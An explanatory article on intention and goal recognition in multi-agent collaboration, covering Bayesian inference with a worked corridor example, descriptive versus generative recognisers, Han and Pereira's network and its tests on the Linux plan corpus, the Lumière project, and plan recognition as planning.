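# Intention recognition in multi-agent collaboration, and the case for generative models

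## What is intention recognition, and what makes a model of it descriptive or generative?

Intention recognition means inferring what an agent is trying to do from what it does. The agent and the observer can each be a person, a robot or a program. *Prediction of intent in robotics and multi-agent systems* (Demiris, 2007), a review of the subject, lists assistive robotics, computer games, decision support and intelligent tutoring among its uses. Teammates who can recognize one another's intentions can divide the work, help each other and keep out of each other's way without announcing every step.

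The subject goes back at least to 1978, when Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson posed what they called the plan recognition problem, which is to infer an actor's goal from a sequence of actions and arrange those actions into a plan with goals and subgoals. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), explains how researchers came to divide this into several problems. Activity recognition labels noisy sensor data, for instance by cutting a football video into passes and throw-ins. Goal recognition assigns a goal, perhaps with a probability, to a clean sequence of symbols. Plan recognition returns a whole structure, with the steps already taken and the steps still to come.

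Researchers don't agree on where intention recognition belongs on that list. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) gives it as another common name for goal recognition. In the tutorial, Geib tells people to stop using the term "intent recognition" because they mean incompatible things by it, from commitment to a plan, as in philosophy, to the outcome a senior officer wants. That is reasonable advice for anyone who only wants to identify the goal. But the literature on collaboration still uses the term, and there is a definition that makes it useful.

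### Goals, plans and intentions

*Understanding and sharing intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), a paper in developmental psychology, defines an intention as the plan an agent has chosen and committed itself to, together with the goal that plan serves. The definition follows the philosopher Michael Bratman. To explain what infants understand about actions, Tomasello and colleagues modelled action itself, using control theory. A thermostat has a reference temperature, a way of changing the room's temperature, and a thermometer for comparing the room with the reference. A person who wants to open a closed box likewise has a goal, some means of acting, and a way of checking the result. The person also chooses among means, such as fetching a key from the drawer or cutting the box with scissors. Demiris adopted the definition for robots two years later.

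A goal is a state of the world that an agent is trying to bring about, and a plan is a course of action that would achieve it. An agent can know several plans for one goal, as well as plans for goals it does not have. It has an intention once it has settled on a plan. Tomasello and colleagues use "goal" only for the representation inside the agent's head and call the external state "the desired result". From here on, "goal" means the external state, which is more convenient for building a recogniser because a designer can write it down and a program can check whether it holds.

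Goals can be nested. The plan of opening the box with a key creates a subgoal, having the key in hand, and opening the box may itself be only a means of getting at a birthday present. Identifying the goal of a person walking to the drawer therefore requires choosing a level first. In practice, designers do this by listing candidate goals, and a recogniser can choose only from that list. Demiris remarks that people use "goal" and "intention" interchangeably, but tend to say "goal" for a nearby end state and "intention" for something longer-term or higher-level.

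A child approaching the box with new scissors may want it open, or may want to be the one who cuts it open. Tomasello and colleagues suggest telling these goals apart by opening the box before the child arrives and seeing whether the child is pleased or upset. Some collaborative goals also depend on who acts, because the agent wants to do the thing together with somebody. When it matters to the agent who opens the box, an assistant that infers "open box" and rushes ahead has recognised the wrong goal.

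### Keyhole, intended and obstructed recognition

How much an observer can trust what it sees depends on whether the agent knows about the observer and how it responds to being watched. Demiris borrows a scheme from Kanno and colleagues that distinguishes three cases. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer. In intended recognition, the agent knows about the observer and cooperates, for instance by keeping the important part of a demonstration in view. In obstructed recognition, the agent knows about the observer and tries to hide what it is doing. Mirsky and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but they call the third case "adversarial" and count an agent that knows about the observer but does not care as a keyhole case.

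Deception is harder still for the observer, because a deceptive agent carries out actions that do not belong to its intention. Demiris leaves obstruction and deception aside, as does most work on collaboration, with good reason. But ordinary teamwork involves both keyhole and intended recognition. A cook who crosses the kitchen absorbed in a recipe is a keyhole case. On noticing a helper, the same cook may reach for the pan a little more obviously than necessary as a signal, and an observer that treats the exaggeration as mere inefficiency will misread it.

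### One action, several intentions

An agent's actions don't uniquely determine its intentions, even when the agent is fully cooperative. Demiris calls this the problem of inversion. In his example, someone who deliberately pushes you has the immediate goal of moving you, but they may be angry or may have seen that you are in danger. Tomasello and colleagues make the same point about passing an object to someone, which may be giving, lending, returning, trading or selling it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, describe the task as ill-posed. Predicting actions from an intention is comparatively easy, but inferring an intention from actions means recovering something rich from very little data, and several answers fit.

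An observer also cannot rely on the outcome to infer the goal, because attempts sometimes fail. In an experiment by Meltzoff that Demiris recounts, 18-month-old children watched an adult try to do something and fail. The children then did what the adult had been trying to do, although they had never seen it done, rather than copying the failed movements. The clues that Tomasello and colleagues list for such cases include disappointment and another try, which usually follow a failed attempt, and surprise, which follows an accident.

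An observer needs a way to weigh the candidate goals. A corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 from left to right, can show how this works. A partner stands in cell 3, with tomatoes in cell 0 and plates in cell 6, and is equally likely to have come for either. At each moment the partner takes one step left or right. The observer sees the steps but not the goal.

In the usual vocabulary, a state describes everything that affects what can happen next. Here that is only the partner's cell, as long as nobody moves the tomatoes or the plates. The actions are "left" and "right". A transition function gives the state that each action leads to, so "left" in cell 3 leads to cell 2. Mirsky and colleagues define the environment of a recognition problem by its states, actions and transition function, plus the possible starting states and goals. Adding rewards or costs for the steps gives a Markov decision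 process, the standard mathematical model of a task, in which an action may also lead to different states with different probabilities.

Let $g$ stand for a goal and $o$ for the actions observed so far. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the goal in the light of the actions:

$$P(g \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(o \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

$P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions, which here is 0.5 for each goal. $P(o \mid g)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. $P(g \mid o)$ is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the actions. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidate goals and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

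Suppose an observer initially thinks a partner is equally likely to want the tomatoes or the plates. In every cell along the way, a partner who wants the tomatoes steps left with probability 0.9, and one who wants the plates does so with probability 0.1. After one step left, the posterior probability that the partner wants the tomatoes is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. After a second step left, the likelihoods are 0.81 and 0.01, and the posterior rises to about 0.988. If the second step is to the right instead, both likelihoods are 0.09 and the posterior returns to 0.5.

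The inversion problem appears in this example if the plates are also in cell 0. A step left is then equally probable under both goals, so the posterior stays at 0.5 however many steps the observer watches. Context can break the tie by changing the prior. An observer who has noticed that a soup on the stove lacks only tomatoes might start with a probability of 0.8 for the tomatoes instead of 0.5. In the original corridor, one step to the right would lower that observer's posterior for the tomatoes to about 0.31, compared with 0.1 for an observer who doesn't know about the soup.

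In the corridor each goal has one sensible plan, so an observer who recognises the goal has more or less recognised the intention. If there were two routes to the plates, the observer would also need a posterior over plans, computed by the same rule. Mirsky and colleagues write this posterior as $P(\pi \mid o)$, where π is a complete plan.

### Where the likelihoods come from

Nothing in Bayes' rule explains the 0.9. Somebody or something has to supply it, and here the two approaches part company.

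Demiris divides models of intention recognition into descriptive and generative. A descriptive recogniser extracts low-level features from sensor data and matches them against stored representations. These can be labelled with the goals, beliefs and intentions behind the behaviour, and the recogniser returns the label of the best match. A generative recogniser has hidden variables that represent the causes of behaviour. It uses them to generate behaviour, compares the result with what the agent did, and adjusts the variables until the two agree. In robotics, the causes are often control programs that can drive a body. In the HAMMER architecture, for example, a robot predicts the next move of the person it is watching by running its own control programs without moving its motors.

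This approach does not require a body. Demiris also mentions model tracing, which John Anderson and colleagues developed for tutoring software. The software contains a runnable model of the student's skill in a subject such as algebra. The designers add faulty rules to the model and run it. If a faulty rule produces the student's errors, it may explain what the student has misunderstood.

Suppose two observers want to infer a partner's goal from the partner's first step in a corridor. One uses a descriptive model. It has watched a hundred trips for tomatoes, ninety of which began with a step to the left, so it gives "left" a probability of 0.9 under the tomato goal. The other uses a generative model. It has never seen anybody fetch anything, but it has a map, knows what a step does, and assumes that people mostly take the shorter route. The tomatoes are three steps away for a partner who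 goes left at once, and five for a partner who first steps right and has to come back, so this observer also gives "left" a high probability under the tomato goal. It needs a rule to convert these step counts into a probability, and the choice of rule matters a good deal. Both observers then apply Bayes' theorem to their likelihoods and may well get the same posterior.

If someone swaps the tomatoes and the plates overnight, the observer with the record will be confidently wrong the next morning, while the observer with the map only has to redo a small calculation. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) invert a model of an agent that tends to act rationally. They list as one advantage of this approach that it can predict what the agent will do in new situations or when the constraints of the environment change. The advantage is limited, since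 a designer who foresaw the swap could have kept a separate record for each layout. The record would also include habits that the map leaves out, such as the partner stepping right first to greet a colleague.

In an experiment by Woodward, babies of about six months expected a human hand to keep reaching for the object it had reached for before, but did not expect this of a claw-shaped garden tool. Some psychologists take this as evidence that babies of that age see actions as directed at goals. Tomasello and colleagues think that familiarity with what people typically do would be enough to explain it, but that an observer with only such familiarity can hardly predict behaviour in new situations. An observer who understands that people pursue goals can predict it in some new situations, and one who understands that people choose between plans can do so in many. This shows why the swap in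 the corridor is a fair test of what an observer knows, though none of it shows that a child runs anything like a planner.

Current work on goal recognition draws much the same contrast in different terms. *Planning as Goal Recognition* distinguishes two approaches. The first, which goes back to Kautz and Allen in 1986, uses a plan library, a stored list of the known ways of reaching each goal. The second, proposed by Ramírez and Geffner in 2009 and 2010, treats recognition as a planning problem, so a goal becomes more likely the better the observed actions agree with an optimal or near-optimal plan for it. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone's 2018 survey of ways in which agents predict one another, also treats these as separate methods. It includes what may be the simplest stored model, "fictitious play", a game theory idea from 1951 in which each player models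 the other only by the frequencies of the other's past moves.

### "Generative", "descriptive" and "prescriptive"

Unfortunately the labels do not travel well. In statistics a Bayesian network, the standard example of a descriptive model in work on intention recognition, is a generative model. Such a network is a graph of variables with a table for each one, giving its probabilities for every setting of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Multiplied together, the tables define a joint distribution, a probability for every combination of values:

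$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(x_k \mid \mathrm{pa}_k)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_k$ stands for the parents of $x_k$. For the first step in the corridor this is just $P(g)\,P(a \mid g)$, the prior for the goal times the probability of the step under that goal. Anyone who has these tables can produce imaginary trips by tossing a coin for the goal and then drawing a step from the matching row. Bishop (2006), in *Graphical Models*, a textbook chapter, calls the results "fantasy" data, and explains that such models often go by the name "generative" because they capture the process by which the data arose. Murphy (2001), in *An introduction to graphical models*, simply lists "generative models" among the other names for Bayesian networks.

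So by the statistician's standard, the observer with the hundred recorded trips also has a generative model. Statisticians contrast generative models with discriminative ones, which compute the probability of each goal directly from the actions and cannot produce actions.

The term "descriptive" has an older use in computer vision. Guo, Zhu and Wu (2001), in *Visual Learning by Integrating Descriptive and Generative Methods*, use it for models such as Markov random fields, which are graphs without arrows that record which features tend to occur together. Their generative class includes the hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes over time and produces visible signals. Zhu, in *Statistical Modeling and Conceptualization of Visual Patterns*, has four classes: descriptive, generative, causal Markov and discriminative models. Demiris's review also gives the Markov random field as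 a descriptive example, so its usage is close to this older one. But Murphy shows that a hidden Markov model is a Bayesian network extended over time, so papers that call Bayesian networks descriptive would class it as descriptive, while the vision papers class it as generative.

In *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents*, Zhang, Zeng and Chen (2022) are among those who call Bayesian networks descriptive. They offer a "prescriptive" model instead, which contains sequences of states and actions that specify what an agent with a given intention does. "Prescriptive" sounds like Demiris's "generative", and the motivation is similar. They want to represent how an agent acts to reach its goal, without the labour of building a network.

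In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents first learn approximate plans by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. From these plans the method extracts the longest common sequences of actions that lead to certain landmarks, which are states from which an observer can infer a lot about where the agent is heading. When a new agent appears, the recogniser measures how far its actions overlap with each stored sequence and scales the results so that they add up to 1. In the corridor, the model would store "left, left, left" for the tomatoes and "right, right, right" for the plates, and a partner who had gone left twice would overlap only with the tomato sequence. The recogniser does no planning while it observes. This is much closer to a plan library than to the observer with the map, so when Zhang and colleagues compare their model with a Bayesian network, they are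 comparing two ways of using stored information. One passage in their results also counts the Bayesian network among the "prescriptive models", which is presumably a slip.

The source of the likelihoods is what matters for collaboration, so from here on "descriptive" and "generative" refer to that source. A descriptive model stores its likelihoods, which experts have written down or somebody has counted from past behaviour. A generative model computes its likelihoods by producing the behaviour that each goal would lead to. A Bayesian network with tables of counts is therefore descriptive, even if statistics textbooks call it generative. The same two-node graph would belong to a generative model if the table for $P(a \mid g)$ were replaced with a planner that computes the entries when they are needed.

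The definition settles some cases that the older labels leave unclear. Demiris treats the "teleological" interpretation of actions as an alternative to both approaches. In this interpretation, an observer accepts an outcome as the goal if the action was an efficient way of reaching it in the circumstances. Judging efficiency requires working out what an agent with that goal could have done, so the method falls on the computed side.

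Other methods fall between descriptive and generative. Mirsky and colleagues describe a method by Amado and colleagues that trains a separate policy, a rule for choosing actions, for every candidate goal, and later scores the observed actions by the values learned in training. Those values come from behaviour generated for each goal, but the observer uses them as stored entries. If somebody then swaps the tomatoes and the plates, the values go out of date, as counts do, until someone retrains the policies. The same is true of the sequences that Zhang and colleagues store.

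### What changes when the observer has work to do

Misreading the partner in the corridor matters more for a teammate than for a spectator, because the teammate acts on the reading. Suppose the pair need tomatoes and plates, and the teammate will fetch whichever the partner is not fetching. If it sets off for the plates after seeing the partner take one step left, there is a 10 per cent chance that the partner wanted the plates too and that they have duplicated the work. If it waits for a second step left, the chance falls to about 1.2 per cent, but the teammate starts one step later. Agents that have agreed on a plan, or can ask each other, don't face this trade-off. Albrecht and Stone call modelling other agents a key requirement for effective collaboration where such protocols for coordination and communication are missing.

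Collaboration requires more than intention recognition. Tomasello and colleagues review evidence that great apes understand the basics of intentional action but do not take part in activities with joint intentions. They attribute this difference to an additional motivation in humans to share goals and experiences with others.

An observer who acts can also learn more than one who only watches. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) describes this as active goal recognition, in which the observer chooses actions that will reduce its own uncertainty. In the corridor, it might take a few steps towards the tomatoes. A partner who wants them may well stop or turn round, which a partner who wants the plates has no reason to do. Demiris ended the 2007 review with a similar hope that an observer who takes part in a group might uncover connections between the agents' activities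 that passive tracking would miss.

The same influence makes otherwise good evidence unreliable. Mirsky and colleagues use an example from Levine and Williams in which a robot helps Alice with breakfast. Coffee needs a mug and ground beans, and juice needs a glass and pressed oranges. If the robot starts grinding beans because it guessed that Alice wants coffee, she may reach for a mug because the beans are now ready, so the robot should not count the mug as independent confirmation of its guess.

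In the corridor, the likelihood of a step therefore depends on the partner's goal and on the observer's position and actions. With two agents in the seven cells, there are 49 joint positions instead of 7. A partner who came for the plates but sees a teammate already heading for them may sensibly turn left and get the tomatoes instead. A hundred recorded trips by people working alone would contain no such turn.

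## How does a Bayesian network recognise an intention?

The earliest plan recognisers kept every plan that was consistent with the observed actions, and had little basis for choosing among them. If Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport, he may be going on a trip or going to bomb a plane. Preferring the explanation with fewer plans doesn't help, because each explanation has one. Pynadath and Wellman (1995), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, borrow this example from Charniak and Goldman, who solved the problem with prior probabilities, which favour the trip because far more people take trips than bomb planes.

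Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, used rules to build a Bayesian network from a knowledge base of facts about the world, then evaluated the network to find the most probable plans. They worked on understanding stories, which people interpret a little differently from real life. According to Charniak and Goldman (1990), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, people jump to conclusions more readily in stories, and a single parameter of the network seems to control the difference.

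Han and Pereira, in *State-of-the-Art of Intention Recognition and its use in Decision Making*, credit Charniak and Goldman with the first Bayesian model of intention recognition. Han and Pereira's own recogniser is a good example to examine because its parts are small and they tested it on data from real users.

### Causes, intentions and actions

Han and Pereira's *Context-dependent Incremental Decision Making scrutinizing the Intentions of Others* describes a network with three layers of true-or-false variables. The first layer contains causes or reasons for having an intention, such as being thirsty. Arrows run from these causes to the intentions in the second layer, and from the intentions to the actions in the third. An observer can therefore use both the possible causes of an intention and the agent's later actions as evidence about it.

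In the main example, an elderly man lives alone and an assistance system sees him looking for something in the living room. He may want a book, a drink, the TV remote control or the light switch. The causes of his intention are whether he is thirsty, whether he likes reading or television, and whether the light and the television are on. The system can observe only the light and the television.

If the light is off, the network gives the light switch a probability of 1. If the light is on and the television is off, the book is most likely at 0.71, followed by the remote control at 0.50, the drink at 0.49 and the light switch at 0.011. If the television is also on, the remote control rises to 0.80 and the book drops to 0. These probabilities don't add up to 1 because each intention is a separate variable, and the man may want a book and a drink at once. Han and Pereira made up the numbers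 to illustrate the method, so they aren't evidence of how elderly people behave.

### Fragments and the noisy-OR rule

Han and Pereira keep a knowledge base of small fragments and assemble a network from them when they need one, because a single network covering everything the man might do would be large and slow to run inference in. An action fragment links one intention to one action and holds a single number, the probability of the action if the man has that intention. An intention fragment links an intention to its causes. An expert can write or correct one fragment without changing the others, and a program can estimate the probabilities from recorded behaviour.

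When the man starts looking around, the system fetches the four action fragments for "looking". Their probabilities are 0.9 for the book, 0.8 for the remote control, 0.7 for the drink and 0.2 for the light switch. But the network needs a probability of looking for every combination of intentions, and four intentions that can each be true or false have 16 combinations. The noisy-OR rule, which Judea Pearl proposed, fills in the table from the four numbers:

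$$P(A = \text{true} \mid I_1, \ldots, I_N) = 1 - \prod_{i:\, I_i = \text{true}} (1 - q_i)$$

Here $A$ is the action, $I_1$ to $I_N$ are the intentions that might cause it, and $q_i$ is the number in the fragment for intention $I_i$. The rule assumes that each intention the man has can make him look, independently of the others. He fails to look only if every intention fails to make him look, so the rule multiplies the probabilities of failure. If he wants both the book and the remote control, the probability that he looks is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98. With ten intentions, the rule replaces a table of 1,024 entries with ten numbers.

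The saving depends on noisy-OR's assumption, sometimes wrong, that a further intention can't make an action less probable. A man who wants his book but also wants to let his wife sleep may stay where he is, and noisy-OR can't represent that effect. Also, if none of the listed intentions is true, the product is empty and the probability of looking is 0. The recogniser must therefore attribute any looking to at least one listed intention, even if the man looked for another reason. Some versions of noisy-OR add a small "leak" probability to allow for unlisted causes.

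### A network that grows

Each time the system observes a new action, it fetches the fragments for that action, joins them to the current network and recomputes the probability of every intention. It then drops any intention whose probability is below that of the leading one by more than a threshold set by the designer. It treats a dropped intention as false, so it can keep using the part of each table in which that intention is false. The system can restore a dropped intention if a later action suggests it.

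Suppose the light is on, the television is off, and the man now opens the fridge. The system has already dropped the light switch as a candidate. It now adds food, with a probability of 0.8 that someone who wants food opens the fridge, against 0.3 for someone who wants a drink. Food becomes the most probable candidate at 0.63, and the drink rises from 0.49 to 0.55. The book falls from 0.71 to 0.57, although opening a fridge is no evidence against wanting to read. It falls partly because the drink has become more probable, and wanting a drink would also explain why he was looking around.

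A separate logic program, a set of if-then rules, adjusts the probabilities of the causes according to context. One rule sets the probability that the man is hungry to 0.9 if he last ate more than three hours ago. At six in the evening, if he ate at half past five but last drank at two, the probability of food falls to 0.21 and the drink is the most likely intention, at 0.77. If he also drank at half past five, the book is the most likely, at 0.60.

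Other rules determine which intentions the system considers. In a variant of the example, when a burglar alarm is ringing, the system drops the book and the drink as candidates and adds a weapon. When the light is off, the light switch is the only candidate left, so the system doesn't need to build a network. An advantage of this approach is that a designer who learns that the man always watches football can add one rule without explaining how that fact affects the man's reasoning about fridges and books.

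### One intention at a time

The network becomes much simpler if the agent has exactly one intention. The intentions then exclude each other, and Han and Pereira merge them into a single variable with one value per intention. If the observer sees none of the causes, the probability of intention $I_j$ after the actions $A_1$ to $A_m$ is

$$P(I_j \mid A_1, \ldots, A_m) = \frac{P(I_j)\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(A_i \mid I_j)}{\sum_{k} P(I_k)\prod_{i=1}^{m} P(A_i \mid I_k)}$$

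This is Bayes' rule with the likelihood split into one factor for each action, a method known as naive Bayes. It is very fast because, for each new action, the recogniser looks up one stored number per candidate intention and multiplies, so the work grows only linearly with the number of intentions.

In the corridor, a network can store equal priors, P(left | tomato) = 0.9 and P(left | plate) = 0.1. The posterior for the tomatoes is then 0.90 after one step left and 0.988 after two, the same as before. Each step left multiplies the odds on the tomatoes by nine, and each step right divides them by nine.

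So only the number of steps in each direction matters. A partner who steps left twice and then right gives the same posterior, 0.90, as one who steps right and then left twice. A person watching would probably think the first had given up on the tomatoes and the second had corrected a mistake. The partner's position doesn't matter either, because the network has one entry for "left" and uses it in every cell. This is harmless in this corridor, where left leads to the tomatoes from anywhere along the route.

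The formula also treats every action as independent evidence. If the partner walks two steps left to greet a colleague, both steps have the same cause, but the recogniser counts them as two separate signs that the partner wants tomatoes. It can therefore become much more confident than the evidence justifies.

None of this is true of Bayesian networks in general. A designer can add arrows between successive actions, or define "left in cell 3" as a separate action with its own entry. But the tables then have more entries to estimate from the same number of recorded trips.

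### The Linux test

Blaylock and Allen (2004) collected the Linux plan corpus from students, faculty and staff in the computer science department of the University of Rochester. The 56 users received one task at a time, such as finding a file with a given name, and typed commands until they thought they had finished. The corpus has 547 sessions, 19 goals and 43 kinds of command. Sessions contain 1 to 60 commands, with a mean of about six. Users reported success in 457 sessions.

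Han and Pereira estimated the likelihoods by counting commands in these sessions. P(action | intention) is the number of times users typed a command while pursuing a goal, divided by the total number of commands they typed for that goal. For the priors, they used the probabilities with which the collectors had assigned the tasks. To test the recogniser, they had it try to recognise the goal of each session using likelihoods counted from all the other sessions.

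The recogniser guesses only when its leading candidate's probability is above a threshold, and otherwise answers "don't know". Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. Recall is the number of right guesses divided by the number of chances to guess, so a "don't know" lowers recall. Convergence measures how early the recogniser settles on the right goal. If it makes ten guesses in a session and is right from the fourth onwards, convergence is 70 per cent. Han and Pereira average each measure over the sessions. They also let the recogniser name several goals at once, and count the guess as right if the true goal is among them.

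| Goals named | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 78.6% | 30.8% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 84.7% | 46.9% | 79.9% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 87.0% | 51.8% | 82.2% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 88.3% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

When limited to a single guess, the recogniser makes one at only about four commands in ten, and nearly four in five of those guesses are right. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong guess does. A help window that opens at the wrong moment is a nuisance, so a high threshold makes sense there. The same threshold is less suitable for a teammate, who isn't much use if they stand still for most of the job.

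The best earlier results on this corpus came from a variable-order Markov model, which takes account of the order of commands. Han and Pereira report 14 per cent better precision and 13.3 per cent better convergence than that model for the single best guess. They suspect that the earlier system also benefited from finer preprocessing. Ignoring order therefore did little harm on this corpus. The figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the threshold that worked best for each row, but Han and Pereira chose it that way following the earlier work.

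The users differed a good deal in skill and sometimes typed the wrong command. Counting works well despite this. If people who want to find a file often start with an unsuitable command, that command becomes evidence that they want to find a file, and nobody has to explain why they make the mistake. But a command that nobody typed for a goal in the recorded sessions gets a likelihood of zero for that goal. One such command rules the goal out, however well the other commands fit, unless the designer adds a small amount to every count.

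### Players who change their strategy

The Linux users kept the same goal throughout a session and the corpus contains nothing about their reasons, so it can't be used to test the first layer of the network. To test that layer, Han and Pereira simulated players of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

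The recogniser had to identify which of seven well-known strategies a player was using. One was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Han and Pereira treat a strategy as an intention, though by the definition used here it is closer to a plan, since it has no goal. They include the context of each move in its label, so that "defects after being exploited" and "defects after both cooperated" have separate likelihoods. Each strategy depends only on the previous round, which the label already describes, so multiplying the likelihoods loses no information.

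Players made the wrong move by accident 5 per cent of the time. As long as they kept to one strategy, precision and convergence both exceeded 90 per cent at a high enough threshold.

In a harder test, each player played ten rounds, met another player, possibly adopted that player's strategy, and played ten more. With no information about the meeting, the recogniser kept using evidence from the first ten rounds after the player had switched strategies. Precision was about 5 per cent higher when the recogniser was given information about the meeting and how well the two players had been doing, and about 15 per cent higher when it was also given the other player's strategy.

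This result may not carry over to context in other settings, because the recogniser used the same formula for the probability of switching as the simulation did, with the same parameter. Payoffs in the simulation came in multiples of five, and under that formula a player who trailed by five points switched with a probability above 0.99, so the scores almost determined whether a player had switched. The experiment shows that the network can use context when its designer knows exactly how context changes people's minds, but designers of assistants for elderly people don't know this.

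### Lumière and the Office assistant

The best-known attempt to put Bayesian networks into a product began at Microsoft Research in 1993. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) wanted to use mouse and keyboard actions, the state of the document and any typed question to infer what an Excel user needed.

The researchers first tested whether people could recognise a user's intentions. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks, believing that an experimental help system was watching them. The advice came from human experts in another room, who could see the volunteers' screens but didn't know what the tasks were. The experts could often work out what a user was trying to do, sometimes only after a period of confusion, but they were usually uncertain. When they gave bad advice, users took it seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned, which led the experts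 to believe that they had guessed right and to send more of the same. The breakfast robot created the same problem when it ground beans and so gave Alice a reason to reach for a mug.

From these sessions, Horvitz and colleagues drew up classes of evidence, such as searching through several menus, pausing suddenly, or undoing a recent action. Experts then supplied the probabilities, so the network used stored likelihoods. In one small part of the network, a user who needs help tends to pause, but so does a distracted user. A pause alone is therefore weak evidence that the user needs help, while a pause after a search through the menus is stronger evidence.

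The experts also specified how quickly each piece of evidence should lose weight over time, in some cases as a half-life measured in user actions. The prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel. It computed the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment, and opened a small window when that probability passed a threshold that the user could set with a slider. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and closed.

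Much of this never reached customers. The Office Assistant, the animated character that Microsoft shipped with Office '97, covered far more goals, up to thousands in each program, but with shallower models. It kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only a few simple recent actions, and analysed the words of a question separately from what the user had been doing. It also did not calculate whether the user wanted help. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the Bayesian part ran only when users turned to the Assistant, while "a relatively simple rule-based system" brought the character forward with tips. The researchers had worried that this would distract people. Salon (1997) reported that the tips were essentially random. Because the rule-based system produced these interruptions, complaints about them are poor evidence against Bayesian recognition of users' goals. The product's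 commercial release is also little evidence for the method, since it used only a reduced version.

### Networks that start from the agent's planning

Some Bayesian networks represent an agent's reasons for forming an intention as well as the actions that go with it. Pynadath and Wellman argue that plans differ from other patterns because a rational agent makes them, so an observer should ask which plan the agent had reason to make. Their network for highway traffic starts with the situation around a car. Arrows lead from there to the driver's beliefs and preferences, then to a plan such as overtaking, and then to changes of lane and speed.

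Suppose you are in the middle lane of three and the car behind you moves into the right lane. Its driver may be overtaking you or just moving over. With no further information, the network gives overtaking a probability of 0.35, because it assumes that drivers prefer to overtake on the left. If you see that a car to your left blocks that route, the probability rises to 0.53. If there are no other cars nearby, it is 0.61. The driver's movement is the same in all three cases, but the probability changes because the surrounding traffic affects the driver's possible reasons for making it.

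This is still a descriptive model under the definition used here, because no planner runs when a car changes lane and the tables already contain the driver's probable choice in each situation. But Pynadath and Wellman based those entries partly on a model of driving made for an automated taxi, and justified them by what a sensible driver would do. The network can also represent habits that sensible driving wouldn't explain. For example, drivers who don't signal when they pull out to overtake are unlikely to signal when they pull back in, and the network represents this with one extra arrow between the two signals.

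Huber, Durfee and Wellman (1994), in *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition*, were interested in teammates who can't talk to each other safely or without using too many resources. They first used hand-built networks to study how long an observer should wait before acting. In a simulated grid with ten possible destinations, one agent watched another and either met it where it was going or went to the destination farthest from there. With destinations scattered at random, waiting for certainty saved the observer about two moves but added about six time steps. In a layout where an early mistake sent the observer the wrong way, waiting saved about twenty moves and got everyone to their destinations sooner. So how certain the observer should be before acting depends on the task as well as on the recogniser.

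Huber and colleagues devised rules for turning an agent's plans into a network, to avoid building the network by hand. Teammates with the same design or training are likely to have the same plans, so the plans an agent would carry out itself also describe what its partner might do. The goal of a plan becomes a variable, each action becomes a child of that goal, and an arrow joins each action to the next to represent their order. If a plan offers two alternative routes, another arrow makes belief in one reduce belief in the other.

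In their example, two agents on a reconnaissance task take turns to move and to keep watch from cover. When the moving agent reaches its next stop, its partner puts the probability that it has begun or completed the planned move at 0.80. If the moving agent then takes cover, the probability that it has completed the move is 0.83. If it instead turns aside into some bushes, the partner concludes that it is almost certainly hiding and has probably seen an enemy. The partner then goes to help, without either agent having sent a message.

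The plans supplied this network's variables and arrows but not its probabilities, because an executable plan doesn't include how often an agent would choose it. For the probabilities, Huber and colleagues suggested asking an expert, counting how often an action occurs across the plans for a goal, or recording what agents do in practice. If none of these was possible, they would make the alternatives equally probable.

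## How can a planner be used to recognise a goal?

Costs can supply the probabilities that Huber and colleagues couldn't get from an agent's plans. A planner is a program that takes a description of a task and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, preferably at low cost. If agents tend to choose lower-cost plans, an observer can use a planner to work out how an agent with each goal would probably act, without having watched anyone pursue that goal.

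### Goals with an optimal plan that fits

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) uses costs to accept or reject each possible goal. The observer has a list of these goals, a description of the starting situation, and a description of each action: its cost, the conditions it requires, and the facts it makes true or false. The observer accepts a goal if at least one optimal (lowest-cost) plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. The plan may contain other actions in between, so the observer doesn't need to have seen every action.

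In one of their examples, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", reading from the top down. The blocks start in a single pile. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, later lift R off E, and then pick T up from the table. An efficient builder of "year" has no use for T, and in "yeast" T is the bottom block, so it can stay on the table. Only an agent spelling "tray" would need to pick T up again, so "tray" is the only word that fits the observations.

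A planner takes goals as input but not observations, so Ramírez and Geffner rewrite the observations as extra goals. For each observed action, they add an artificial fact that becomes true only if the agent performs that action after all the earlier observed ones. The planner then solves the task twice, once for the original goal and once for the original goal plus the artificial facts. If both plans have the same cost, the observed actions fit an optimal plan for the original goal.

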